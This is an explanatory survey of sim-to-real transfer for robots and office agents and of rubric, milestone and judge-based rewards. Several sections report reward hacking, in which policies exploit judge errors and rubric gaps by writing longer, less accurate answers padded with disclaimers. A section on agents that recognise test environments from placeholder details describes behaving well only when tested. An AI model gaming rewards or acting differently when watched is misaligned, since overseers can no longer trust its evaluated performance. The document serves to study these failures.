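Recent work mixes the two sources from the start. Usually the policy learns to copy recorded demonstrations, some made by real robots and many more made in simulation. *HyperSim* (2026) writes the quantity to be minimized as

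$$L = \alpha L_{\text{sim}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{real}}$$

Each L measures how far the policy's actions are from the demonstrated ones, and α is the chance that the next training example comes from the simulation. Suppose a developer has 100 real demonstrations and 800 simulated ones. Drawing evenly from all 900 makes α about 0.89, so about one example in nine is real. Setting α to 0.5 makes each real demonstration appear eight times as often as each simulated one.

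*Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) reports that adding simulated data improved the performance of a robot arm and a humanoid on real tasks by an average of 38%, even with notable differences between the simulation and the real scenes. *Zero-HLM* (2026) tested a humanoid on three tasks that involved walking and handling objects, with 20 real attempts at each. With 100 real demonstrations in the training data, raising the number of simulated ones from 400 to 800 increased successes from 28 to 32 out of 60, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the task where the paper compares them, both mixtures did worse than 800 simulated demonstrations alone.

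*Zero-HLM* suggests that the two kinds of images still looked too different for the policy to combine them well. The results are compatible, because one paper measures what simulated data adds to real data and the other measures what real data adds to simulated data. The value of a mixture probably depends on which source is weaker, so a developer should test each source alone as well as the mixture.

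### Whether the simulator picks the right policy

Developers also use simulators to choose between policies, and for that a simulator doesn't have to predict exact scores. If it overstated every policy's success by 20 points, it would still put the best one first. Kadian and colleagues therefore proposed the sim-to-real correlation coefficient (SRCC). If policy i scores sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ in reality, and the bars mark averages over all the policies, then

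$$\text{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(r_i-\bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2\,\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}}$$

A value near 1 means that policies that do better in simulation also do better in reality, while a value near 0 means that performance in simulation doesn't predict performance in reality.

Researchers scanned a room with three arrangements of cardboard obstacles, built a replica in the Habitat simulator, and ran nine policies in both. The real runs took 40.5 hours and the simulated ones less than a minute. With sliding switched on, which let the simulated robot slide along obstacles it hit, nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation, while real success rates varied widely. The sim-vs-real correlation coefficient (SRCC) for success was only 0.18.

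Three of the policies show what sliding concealed. These scores run from 0 to 1 and combine success with the shortness of the route:

| Policy | Simulation with sliding | Simulation without sliding | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera, trained without sliding | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Colour camera, trained with sliding | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Depth estimated from colour images, trained with sliding | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.58 |

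With sliding, the simulator's results would have given a developer almost no reason to prefer one policy to another. Without it, the simulator correctly ranked the first policy ahead. Across all nine policies, the SRCC for success rose to 0.844, and the simulator put five of the 36 pairs in the wrong order on the combined score, down from nine.

The improved correlation of 0.844 is probably too high, because Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of sliding and movement noise on the same nine policies and kept the one with the highest correlation. With only nine policies, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.97. But they had a good reason to remove sliding regardless of its effect on the correlation, since real robots don't slide. The best setting also had no movement noise, contrary to what Jakobi and colleagues found. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their noise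 formula didn't match the real robot.

Models that score higher on a general-purpose benchmark can even tend to do worse on real robots. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared image-processing models for robots. Their scores on CortexBench, a collection of simulated tasks, had a correlation (SRCC) of −0.475 with their results on real robots. In simulations built to match the real set-up, the correlation was 0.895.

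SIMPLER, a set of simulated kitchen and tabletop tasks, applies the same test to policies trained on real robots. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced it and reports a strong correlation between simulated and real results. The paper also measures ranking errors with the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this takes the largest real performance gap between it and any policy that the simulator misranked against it, then averages these gaps over all the policies. Ranking a poor policy above a good one therefore raises the score much more than swapping two nearly equal ones. Researchers still use SIMPLER, for example in *GIFT* (2026), but the correlation needs rechecking for new kinds of policy, which may run into simulator errors that the old ones didn't.

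Both a simulator's physics and its verifier can be wrong. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a verifier that passes a robot for pushing a part to the right depth, even though the part wouldn't stay in a real fixture. Modeling friction more accurately wouldn't solve this. The remedy is to compare the verifier's results with physical ones and rewrite the verifier accordingly.

### Walking, grasping and dexterous work today

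Walking is the skill that has transferred best from simulation to real robots. Aljalbout and colleagues report that training on thousands of simulated robots at once has produced four-legged robots, and more recently two-legged ones, that cope well with difficult ground. By 2023, four years after it first learned to walk, the four-legged robot ANYmal could choose its own path through an obstacle course and climb onto a platform 0.9 metres high, according to *ANYmal Parkour* (2023). Drones trained in simulation have also beaten human racing champions.

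Robots can now grasp and rearrange objects on a table after training in simulation, and some can assemble parts. Many developers give the policy depth measurements instead of colour images, because simulators reproduce shapes more faithfully than lighting and the look of surfaces. Dexterous work remains harder than walking, because a hand turning an object makes many small contacts at once, any of which may slip, while a walking robot mostly touches firm ground with its feet. Soft materials are also hard, since most simulators treat objects as perfectly rigid.

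Aljalbout and colleagues say it is unclear whether simulation will remain a major tool in robotics. One alternative is to learn the whole simulator from recordings of the real world. This could narrow the gap between simulation and reality, but such models make larger errors the further ahead they predict. People are difficult to simulate either way. Most robot simulators represent them as simple figures with fixed movements and a few basic reactions, and a policy can learn to exploit these simplifications too.

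## Moving from simulated to real office work

Suppose the retailer trains an agent on a simulated support desk and then connects it to the real one. The order system returns error messages the agent has never seen, some customer files lack a postcode, and managers allow an unwritten exception to the refund rule. These differences are an office version of the reality gap, which roboticists measure by running the policy on a real robot. Developers of office agents have mostly tested how well they transfer from one simulation to another, with a few tests on real software or live services.

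### Results outside the training environment

Most of these agents trained in environments already described. The exception comes from Kang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, who built environments around an agent's own failures. Several of the tests are also new here. OfficeBench has tasks that span programs such as Word, Excel, calendars and email. API-Bank has 73 runnable versions of common online tools. SWE-bench Verified asks an agent to fix 500 problems that people reported in real open-source software, and MCP-Universe connects it to working services for maps, financial data and web browsing. Scores are percentages:

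| Trained in | Model | Test | What the test runs on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent World Model | Qwen3 8B | τ²-bench | another simulation | 26.4 | 33.5 |
| Simia | Qwen2.5 32B | τ²-bench, airline and retail | another simulation | 36.9 | 58.9 |
| TRACE | Qwen3 30B | τ²-bench, airline and retail | another simulation | 32.9 | 48.2 |
| Simia | Qwen2.5 7B | OfficeBench | another simulation | 19.2 | 49.6 |
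| SynthTools | Qwen3 4B | API-Bank | imitations of real tools | 76.1 | 81.3 |
| Agent World Model | Qwen3 8B | Berkeley leaderboard | a mixture | 53.8 | 65.9 |
| SynthTools | Qwen3 4B | Berkeley leaderboard, "Live" part | real interfaces, by the paper's account | 43.2 | 53.8 |
| TRACE | Qwen3 30B | SWE-bench Verified | real software projects | 26.0 | 41.0 |
| Agent World Model | Qwen3 8B | MCP-Universe | live services | 6.7 | 11.2 |

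Every score rose, but the gain on live services is the least certain. The MCP-Universe percentages fit a test of 179 tasks, so the 8-billion-parameter model went from 12 successes to 20, which could be luck. It still failed almost nine tasks in ten. The 4-billion and 14-billion models also improved, and successes across all three sizes rose from 38 to 54 out of 537, which makes a real effect more likely but does not prove one.

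Wang and colleagues also found that training helped much more with short tasks than with long ones. On the Berkeley leaderboard, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 26.7 points on tasks that needed the fewest tool calls and 1.1 on those that needed the most. Office work often involves long chains of steps, so the average gain probably overstates what a retailer would see.

The SynthTools models started as versions of Qwen3 that had only learned to continue text, then learned by imitating transcripts from gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model. Almost any practice with tools might therefore have helped them. Castellani and colleagues claim only that the skills may transfer to some real environments.

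Simia's large gains came from training on data similar to the test tasks. Li and colleagues generated the OfficeBench training transcripts from 76 of the benchmark's single-program tasks, then tested the model on tasks that used two or three programs. For τ²-bench, they started from about 5,000 airline and retail conversations similar to the benchmark's. This approach would suit a retailer that has a few examples of its own work and wants more, but the results don't show that the agent could handle a different kind of office.

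The SWE-bench result is the best evidence of transfer to real material. Kang and colleagues diagnosed the agent's weaknesses and trained it on a separate set of coding tasks. It then beat the 32.6 scored by a method designed for software engineering. A stronger starting model gained less, going from 68.0 to 73.2. However, fixing a program involves no customers or colleagues, and none of the experiments in the table had a trained agent work with either.

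### Fitting the simulation to the office

A retailer could fit its simulated order system to the real one as roboticists do, by replaying each action from a log of past refunds in the simulation and comparing its responses with those in the log. If the real system rejected a refund because the customer's payment hadn't cleared, but the simulated one allowed it, the builder would add the missing rule. The builder can also use the log to measure how often customers forget their order number or write angrily.

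As with the robot pushing a block, a simulation can match the records for the wrong reason. If the log contains few refunds above $200, customers may rarely ask for them, or staff may refuse when they do. A simulation built on either assumption could produce the same number of refunds, but an agent would need to act differently in each. The builder therefore needs records of refused requests as well as completed ones.

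For simulated customers, fitting to records has helped, as Suh and colleagues' test with people showed.

Kang and colleagues used records of a different kind, the agent's own attempts in the place where it will work:

1. Run the agent on the target tasks and separate the successes from the failures.
2. Have a language model list the skills that the tasks require. For each attempt, it marks every skill as unnecessary, present or lacking.
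3. Keep a skill if it is lacking in at least 10% of all failed attempts, and if the agent lacks it at least 20 percentage points more often in failures than in successes. This comparison counts only attempts that needed the skill.
4. Have a model write an environment for each remaining skill, with the target's tools and rules and an automatic check.
5. Train a small add-on to the model's weights for each skill, then train a switch that chooses between the add-ons as the model writes.

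Suppose the retailer's agent fails 100 times and succeeds 100 times. A postcode check is needed in 50 of the failures and 50 of the successes, and the agent skips it in 20 of those failures and 5 of those successes. The skill passes both tests because the agent lacks it in 20% of all failures, and its error rate when the check is needed is 40% in failures and 10% in successes.

On τ²-bench, this method scored 48.2, compared with 38.4 for training in Agent World Model's general environments and 37.8 for GRPO on the target itself. The paper's main text describes a separate set of tasks for diagnosing failures for the coding test but not for τ²-bench, so the method may have had an advantage on τ²-bench. The method requires a target that marks each attempt as a success or a failure. A benchmark does this automatically, but at a real support desk someone would have to judge the attempts.

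### Varying the tools, rules and missing information

Domain randomization is easy to apply to simulated office tasks. For each training task, a program can rename the tools, reword the error messages, set the return period to 30 or 60 days and delete some of the customer's details. The verifier must use the same settings, or it will check a refund on day 45 against the wrong rule. As with tool replies, every attempt in a GRPO group needs the same settings, so that no attempt scores higher because it got easier ones.

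The agent must be able to find out which version it is in. If some simulated firms require a manager's approval for refunds and the agent can't tell which ones, it may learn to ask for approval every time, much as the robot trained for ice drove slowly on every floor. A written policy that states the rule avoids this and gives the agent practice reading policies.

Agent World Model's agents did better with more environments, but those environments differed in tool names, rules and data all at once, so the result doesn't show which mattered most.

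Missing information has a more direct test. Lyu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without the step that removes details from the request and makes the agent ask for them. These scores are averages over the three parts of τ²-bench:

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 18.8 |
| Mathematics and search tasks only | 28.8 |
| Those tasks plus office-style tasks with full instructions | 28.7 |
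| Those tasks plus office-style tasks with details missing | 43.3 |

Training on the office-style tasks did not improve results on τ²-bench until the tasks left out details that the agent had to ask for. The paper suggests that full instructions make every attempt nearly identical, so GRPO has little difference between them to learn from. τ²-bench also requires the agent to talk to a customer, so training with missing details resembled the test more closely.

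Li and colleagues trained one agent in OfficeBench, whose software gives a short, fixed message when an action fails, and another in a simulated office that explained the problem, for instance that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break. When both were tested on OfficeBench, the agent trained with explanations scored 64.7% on two-program tasks and 34.5% on three-program tasks, compared with 60.8% and 28.6% for the other agent. The difference is about five tasks out of 106, too few to show that explanations help. But the agent trained with explanations didn't become dependent on them, since it still coped with the short messages.

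The program around the model can also cause a gap between simulated and real performance. Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter agent that could see only the last three turns of its work. It scored 22.6 on τ²-bench under the same limit, but 9.4 when it could see the whole history, below the untrained model's 15.8. It did worse because it had never been trained with that much information. An agent trained on full histories scored about 16 with or without the limit. A builder can avoid this problem by training the agent with the same memory settings it will have in real work.

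### Letting the agent find out

Before it acts, an office agent can look up a rule, read a record without changing it or ask a colleague, much as a robot can brake gently to test a floor before it needs to stop. Lyu and colleagues base half of their agent's score on whether it asks the necessary questions.

The simulated user never tires of answering questions, but a real colleague does, so a builder should penalize the agent for each question it asks. If answering a question takes $1 of someone's time and a wrong refund costs $40, the question is worth asking when it lowers the chance of a wrong refund by more than 2.5 percentage points. Without a penalty, the agent may ask for facts it could have looked up.

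The agent also has to remember the answer. In a long case, a three-turn limit like Wang and colleagues' could hide what a manager said at the start, so builders who want an agent to investigate first should let it keep notes.

### Mixing in real tasks and holding some back

Lyu and colleagues combined 15,096 synthetic tasks with about 4,000 mathematics and search problems that used a real Python interpreter. They tested the 14-billion-parameter model on three sets of questions with live Google search. It averaged 52.2, compared with 32.3 before training and 48.1 for a model of the same size trained on 30,000 mathematics and search examples. Many simulated tasks with a small share of real ones therefore worked slightly better than a large set of real tasks alone. The researchers had rewritten the 4,000 problems and kept only those with consistent answers, which may explain part of the lead.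 Most of the search questions take fewer than five steps.

The retailer should hold some real cases out of training to check whether the simulation ranks agents correctly. Wang and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this check. They tested 11 agents, untrained or trained in one of three ways, on two mostly simulated benchmarks and on MCP-Universe's live services. Applying the sim-to-real correlation coefficient from robotics to their scores gives 0.77 for the Berkeley leaderboard and 0.45 for τ²-bench. The difference between the two figures could be due to chance, because there were so few agents and several were copies of the same model.

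The 8-billion-parameter model trained with EnvScaler had the highest τ²-bench score of the 11 agents, at 39.4, but the second-lowest score on the live services, at 5.6. A developer who chose by τ²-bench would have picked it over an agent that scored 39.0 there and 12.3 on the live services.

The held-back set has to be fairly large. With 179 tasks and a success rate near 10%, the margin of error is about 4.4 points either way. That is precise enough to notice a very bad choice, but not to distinguish between agents that are nearly equal.

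### Where offices differ from physics

A robot simulator starts from equations of motion that hold everywhere, but an office simulator has no equation for how likely a warehouse manager is to approve an unusual return. That likelihood may also change when a new manager arrives. Varying the simulation can cover such a change only if the builder thinks to include it.

People may also change their behavior in response to the agent. If it asks the manager for approval 20 times a day, she may start approving every request without reading it. Customers who learn that it gives refunds without asking questions may make more claims. Past logs can't show this because they record how people treated the staff who did the job before. The retailer would have to start with a few cases, watch what people do and update the simulation.

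The simulator may make the same mistakes as the agent. In Lyu and colleagues' system, Qwen3 models wrote the tasks, imitated the tools, played the user and judged the result, and the agent was also a Qwen3 model. If none of these models accounts for the possibility that a refund to an expired card can fail, the simulated refund will succeed and the agent will be rewarded. Errors in a physics simulator don't depend in this way on what the robot has already learned. Using a larger Qwen3 model as the simulator made no difference to the agent's scores. Using models from different companies might help, and Wang and colleagues found that both GPT-5 and Claude could generate usable environments. But those models may have learned the same mistakes from similar text.

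Office work is much easier to simulate than robotics in one respect, because a builder can often copy real software exactly. A Python interpreter behaves the same in training as at work, and so does a copy of an open-source project. No robot simulator can copy a floor that well. If the retailer can run a second copy of its order system with invented customers, the gap between simulated and real software nearly disappears. Hwangbo and colleagues used a learned model only for their robot's motors, and a builder could similarly run the real software and use a language model only to simulate the people.

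Exact copies aren't always available. Many services offer no public interface for agents, and those that do may limit the number of requests or change without notice. The retailer might be able to copy its own database but have to imitate the bank that pays the refunds.

### When the agent can recognize the simulation

A robot's policy may react differently to simulated and real images, but it has no concept of a test. Language models, however, are trained on text about software tests, and simulated offices contain many clues that they aren't real. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the simulated customer lives at 123 Main St and has an example.com email address. A return task from SynthTools has the same email domain and a warehouse at 123 Main St, Anytown, USA 12345. Programmers commonly use such details as placeholders.

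An agent that recognizes placeholder names and addresses could check every postcode in the simulation and skip the check with real customers. Training wouldn't correct this, because it rewards the check only in cases that contain the placeholders. The simulation could also rank agents misleadingly, since an agent that behaved well only when it recognized a test could come first. Improving the simulated order system wouldn't help if agents could still recognize the simulation from the names and addresses.

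The retailer can test for the problem by giving the agent the same cases twice, once with placeholder details and once with invented details that resemble its real records. If the agent checks the postcode in 95% of the placeholder cases and 85% of the realistic ones, about 200 cases of each kind would be enough to distinguish the difference from chance. The realistic version may still contain clues that the builder missed, so the retailer should also compare both rates with the rate in the agent's logs from the real desk.

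## Splitting a task into parts that can each be checked

A retailer's database can show whether a refund went through, but it can't show whether a report on the second warehouse gives good advice. Someone can still check parts of the work, and there are three ways to divide it:

- **Criteria for the finished report.** A judge marks the report against a rubric.
- **Milestones along the way.** The model earns credit for steps such as obtaining the order data or getting a quote for the rent.
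- **Separate subtasks.** Copies of a model answer the questions about rent, wages and delivery times, someone checks each answer, and another copy combines them.

### Solving the parts separately

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) at OpenAI proposed iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, as a way to train models on tasks too complex for a person to do or judge. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, copies of the model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. Its copies are now slightly better, so they can help with harder questions in the next round.

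In one of the five test tasks, the model was given a rule that moves each of 64 items to a new position and had to find where an item ends up after many applications of the rule. For 40 applications, the method has the model find where the item is after 20, then where an item starting there is after another 20. A model that can handle 20 applications can therefore produce training answers for 40 without anyone supplying the correct ones.

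On all five tasks, the model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, but used about twice as much computing per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But the tasks were puzzles with exact answers, and a short program split the questions in place of a person. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks. They give the example of choosing between two designs for a transit system, and divide the choice into usefulness, cost and risks. The person combining the answers must still decide how much money a more reliable service is worth, just as the retailer's owner must decide how much faster deliveries are worth.

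Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried splitting on a real task, summarizing whole novels. The books averaged more than 100,000 words, and their GPT-3 models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time:

1. A program cuts the book into passages.
2. The model summarizes each passage, with the summaries of earlier passages as context.
3. The program joins a group of these summaries, typically 10 to 13, and the model summarizes the result.
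4. This repeats until one summary covers the whole book.

People wrote example summaries for single steps and later chose the better of two summaries from the model. Their choices were used to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. Each person had to read only the input to one step. Having people read entire books would have cost over 50 times as much per piece of training data.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent to be in the models' training data. They wrote their own summaries and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and over 15% a 5. People's summaries were much better on average, and the model's often read like a list of events.

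Summaries of whole books got lower ratings than summaries at any single step, because mistakes accumulated from step to step. People judged each summary only against its own input, so one that faithfully repeated an earlier mistake could get full marks. The model also made mistakes when it lacked context. Given only a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks for the heroine's hand, it wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The method can also miss a theme such as growing resentment if every sign of it is too small to appear in a chapter summary.

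Training on the higher steps did little to fix this. A model trained only on the first group of passages and the step that joined them did about as well as one trained on the whole process. Wu and colleagues suggest one difficulty was that every change to the model also changed the summaries it later had to combine, so the higher steps kept receiving unfamiliar text.

Newer models can read a whole novel without having it split into parts, but a person who has to compare two summaries of a long book still needs the splitting.

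### Rewarding milestones

Splitting can also help a model learn a long task that it rarely finishes. Suppose a task has four stages and an agent has a 30% chance of passing each one. It finishes only 0.8% of the time, so about 59% of groups of 64 attempts will contain no success. If only completion is rewarded, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from those groups. With a reward for each stage, about 19 attempts per group would pass the first stage and score higher than the rest.

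A program can detect some milestones without a judge, from changes in the environment. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) does this in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, where picking up or heating an object can count as a milestone. In the WebShop simulation, moving to a page closer to the right product counts. The method splits each attempt into segments at the milestones and assigns rewards within each segment. This can give a useful early action more credit than a later mistake, whereas standard GRPO gives both the same advantage. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) trains a separate model to estimate progress from the subgoals completed so far, and rewards each action according to how much the estimate changes.

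Rewarding progress raised a small policy's success rate by 16 points on the repaired websites of Zhang and colleagues. A program measured progress from the site's records, so the policy couldn't earn credit just by claiming to have completed a step.

Partial credit can also teach the wrong behaviour. Suppose the warehouse task gives 0.2 points for each of four milestones and 0.2 for the right recommendation. A policy that reaches every milestone but always recommends the wrong option scores 0.8. One that reaches two milestones and always recommends the right option scores 0.6, so training would favour the first. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) warn in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* that simple rewards for partial progress often have this kind of bias. They propose an unbiased reward for each segment of the work, based on one reference solution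 per problem. On extremely hard mathematics problems, their method improved the model, while rewarding only the final answer did not.

Another remedy is to give credit for intermediate steps only when the final answer is right. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a method called LongTraceRL that does this. With this rule, the wrong recommendation no longer earns 0.8, but the original problem returns when every attempt fails, because none gets credit for its correct steps.

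### Scoring a finished answer with a rubric

A rubric can be used even when the work leaves no record of its steps. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a general formula for the reward. Each criterion k has a weight wₖ, which is positive for something the response should contain and negative for something it should avoid. The judge sets gₖ to 1 if the criterion describes the response and to 0 if it doesn't:

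$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{k:\,w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The warehouse report might have this rubric:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| The sums for rent and wages are right | 5 |
| The report uses the retailer's own order volumes | 3 |
| The report considers enlarging the present site | 1 |
| The report counts the same saving twice | −2 |

The weights add up to 11 when the minus sign is ignored. A report that meets only the first two criteria scores 10/11 (0.91), or 8/11 (0.73) if it counts a saving twice. An empty report scores 2/11, because it gets credit for not counting a saving twice.

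In Rubrics as Rewards, Gunjal and colleagues showed GPT-4o and o3-mini reference answers to about 40,000 medical and science questions and had them write a rubric for each question. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is to start with about 150 to avoid overcorrecting. The rubric gives 5 points for the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 units, and fewer points for explaining the caution and using the patient's data.

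They used these rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The 31% gain on HealthBench was over a model trained on a single score from 1 to 10, given by a judge that had no reference answer. The gain was much smaller when that judge could see the reference answer. Rubrics written for each question worked better than general criteria applied to every question.

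A separate experiment trained models on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Single mark, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Single mark, with reference answer | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Machine-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

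Adding either a reference answer or a rubric raised the score by about 8 points, and adding both raised it by 12. A developer who already has good reference answers would therefore gain about 4 points by turning them into rubrics. Someone still has to write the reference answers, which is difficult when experts disagree about the right advice.

These results probably favour rubrics, because HealthBench also marks answers with rubrics. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini both gave the training rewards and marked the test answers, so a model that learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes in training could benefit from the same mistakes in the test.

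### Exact checks for some criteria

A response to the bicarbonate question that recommended all 780 units could still earn 8 of the rubric's 23 points for using the right formula and the patient's data. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, avoid this by setting the whole reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more.

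The main change is to use exact checks for some criteria and a model's judgement for the rest. The questions are about images, and a criterion might concern the time on a clock or an object's position. For such a criterion, a language model finds the relevant value in the response and a program compares it with the correct one. For criteria that require judgement, such as whether an explanation has the right meaning, the language model gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. About 61% of the training criteria had exact checks.

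The model that finds the value in the response isn't given the correct value, because it might copy that instead of reading the response. It isn't given the image either, since it might work out the answer itself and credit a response that never gave it. Checking of the warehouse report could be divided in the same way. A program would compare the stated annual rent with the lease, and a judge would decide whether the report had seriously considered enlarging the present site.

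Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on three sets of questions and averaged its scores over 15 image benchmarks. The untrained model scored 73.5:

| Training questions | Reward for final answer only | Reward from mixed rubric |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The mixed rubric did better each time, but it also added criteria and changed how they were combined, so the table doesn't show what the exact checks contributed. A separate audit tested this by measuring how often the system wrongly gave credit on 1,000 deliberately bad responses. Removing the exact comparison raised the error rate from 11.5% to 15.1% on responses with no final answer, and from 18.0% to 21.2% on responses designed to fool the system. Accuracy on ordinary responses was about 95% either way, so testing only those would have missed the benefit.

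On the responses designed to fool the system, the error rate was higher for criteria with exact checks (21.4%) than for judged ones (13.7%). The two groups contain different criteria, so this isn't a direct comparison of the methods. But it shows that an exact check offers limited protection if a response can mislead the model that extracts the value to be checked.

### How policies exploit a rubric

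A policy can raise its rubric score without improving its answers if the judge marks a criterion wrongly or if the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues measured these two problems separately. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, then marked the responses.

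To find judging errors, they compared the training judge with the panel on the same responses and the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit and calculated how much of that credit all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | New credit rejected by the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
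| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of the medical criteria in the untrained model's responses. By the end of training, about two-thirds of the new credit was wrong, because training reinforces whatever the judge accepts. The 14-billion and 32-billion parameter versions of the policy showed the same pattern in medicine.

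The policy's HealthBench scores, which a different model graded, were also lower when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge. The score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 after 200 steps, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, it reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

The panel's verdicts aren't ground truth. In a separate test of agreement with medical and science experts, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100, and gpt-oss-120b scored about 80. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. Judges that differed modestly in their agreement with experts therefore differed greatly in how much the policy could exploit them. The experiment used only one training run for each setting, so the exact figures may vary.

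The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size:

- In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted part of a criterion as the whole. For the warehouse, it might credit a report for covering rent and wages when the report covered only rent.
- In 34.6%, it credited something that the response had only implied or had left unsupported.
- In 29.4%, it accepted a related idea, or the right topic with the wrong claim.

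The judge's instructions explicitly required every part of a criterion to be met. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges. The stronger judge therefore made fewer mistakes of each kind but still made some of all three.

To find gaps in the rubrics, the panel compared responses from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it. In medicine, with gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Its average ratings, from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

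| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The policy had learned to write longer responses, which grew from an average of 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more factual claims, including more false ones. It also met 60.4% of the criteria for safety disclaimers, up from 25.6%, and a standard warning is often enough to meet one. The rubrics rewarded these habits because 90.2% of their weight was for including something, and only 8.6% depended on being correct or leaving something out. The researchers didn't train a policy on rubrics with different proportions, so the link between the rubrics' weighting and these habits is only a correlation.

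The comparison without the rubric wasn't neutral either, because the panel was told to score conciseness, among other qualities, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Doctors or patients might mind the length less, but the fall in factual correctness is harder to excuse.

A stronger training judge reduced the loss of quality but didn't prevent it. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini, overall quality fell by 0.95 points rather than 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 rather than 1.65 in science. Even in science, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons against the untrained one when the panel judged without the rubric. A perfect judge would still have rewarded the model for adding disclaimers if the rubric listed them as a criterion.

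Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to decide when to stop training without using a panel. They show the policy the rubric and have it write a response, then calculate how likely it would have been to write the same response without the rubric. That likelihood should rise as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the likelihood stopped rising partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. The judge's scores kept rising until around the end. But this method would not detect a gap in the rubric, because it treats a response that follows the rubric as the ideal.

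### When good parts make a bad whole

Even if every part of the warehouse report passes its check, the parts may not fit together. Suppose one part correctly estimates that a second site would save $120,000 a year on deliveries if it shipped half of all orders. Another correctly finds a building for $90,000 a year. The plan appears to save $30,000 a year. But if the building is large enough for only a quarter of the orders, the saving on deliveries falls to about $60,000 and the plan loses about $30,000 a year. A criterion requiring both parts to assume the same number of orders would catch this, but only if someone thought to include it.

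A rubric can also contain a bad criterion. One science question reported by Gunjal and colleagues is about how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers". The machine-written rubric includes the same word and awards 4 points for explaining the effect of immulcifiers. A response could earn those points by confidently explaining the effect, but would lose them if it only pointed out the mistake.

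The more parts there are, the more likely a judge is to get at least one wrong. If a judge is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets ten judgements all correct only 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). Yu and colleagues trained a judge that was right on 95.0% of criteria but marked every criterion correctly in only 87.3% of responses. Each response had about three criteria, so independent errors would have given about 85%. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed averaged 26 criteria. A judge with 92% accuracy and independent errors would get all 26 right only about 11% of the time.

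How much one error matters depends on how the parts are combined. In a weighted average, one wrong verdict changes the score a little, and random errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. When each subtask builds on the last, as in the book summaries, one early mistake can spoil everything after it. A rule that gives zero for failing any essential criterion is also sensitive to a single wrong verdict. Training a policy on these scores soon makes the errors less random, because the policy learns which ones raise its score.

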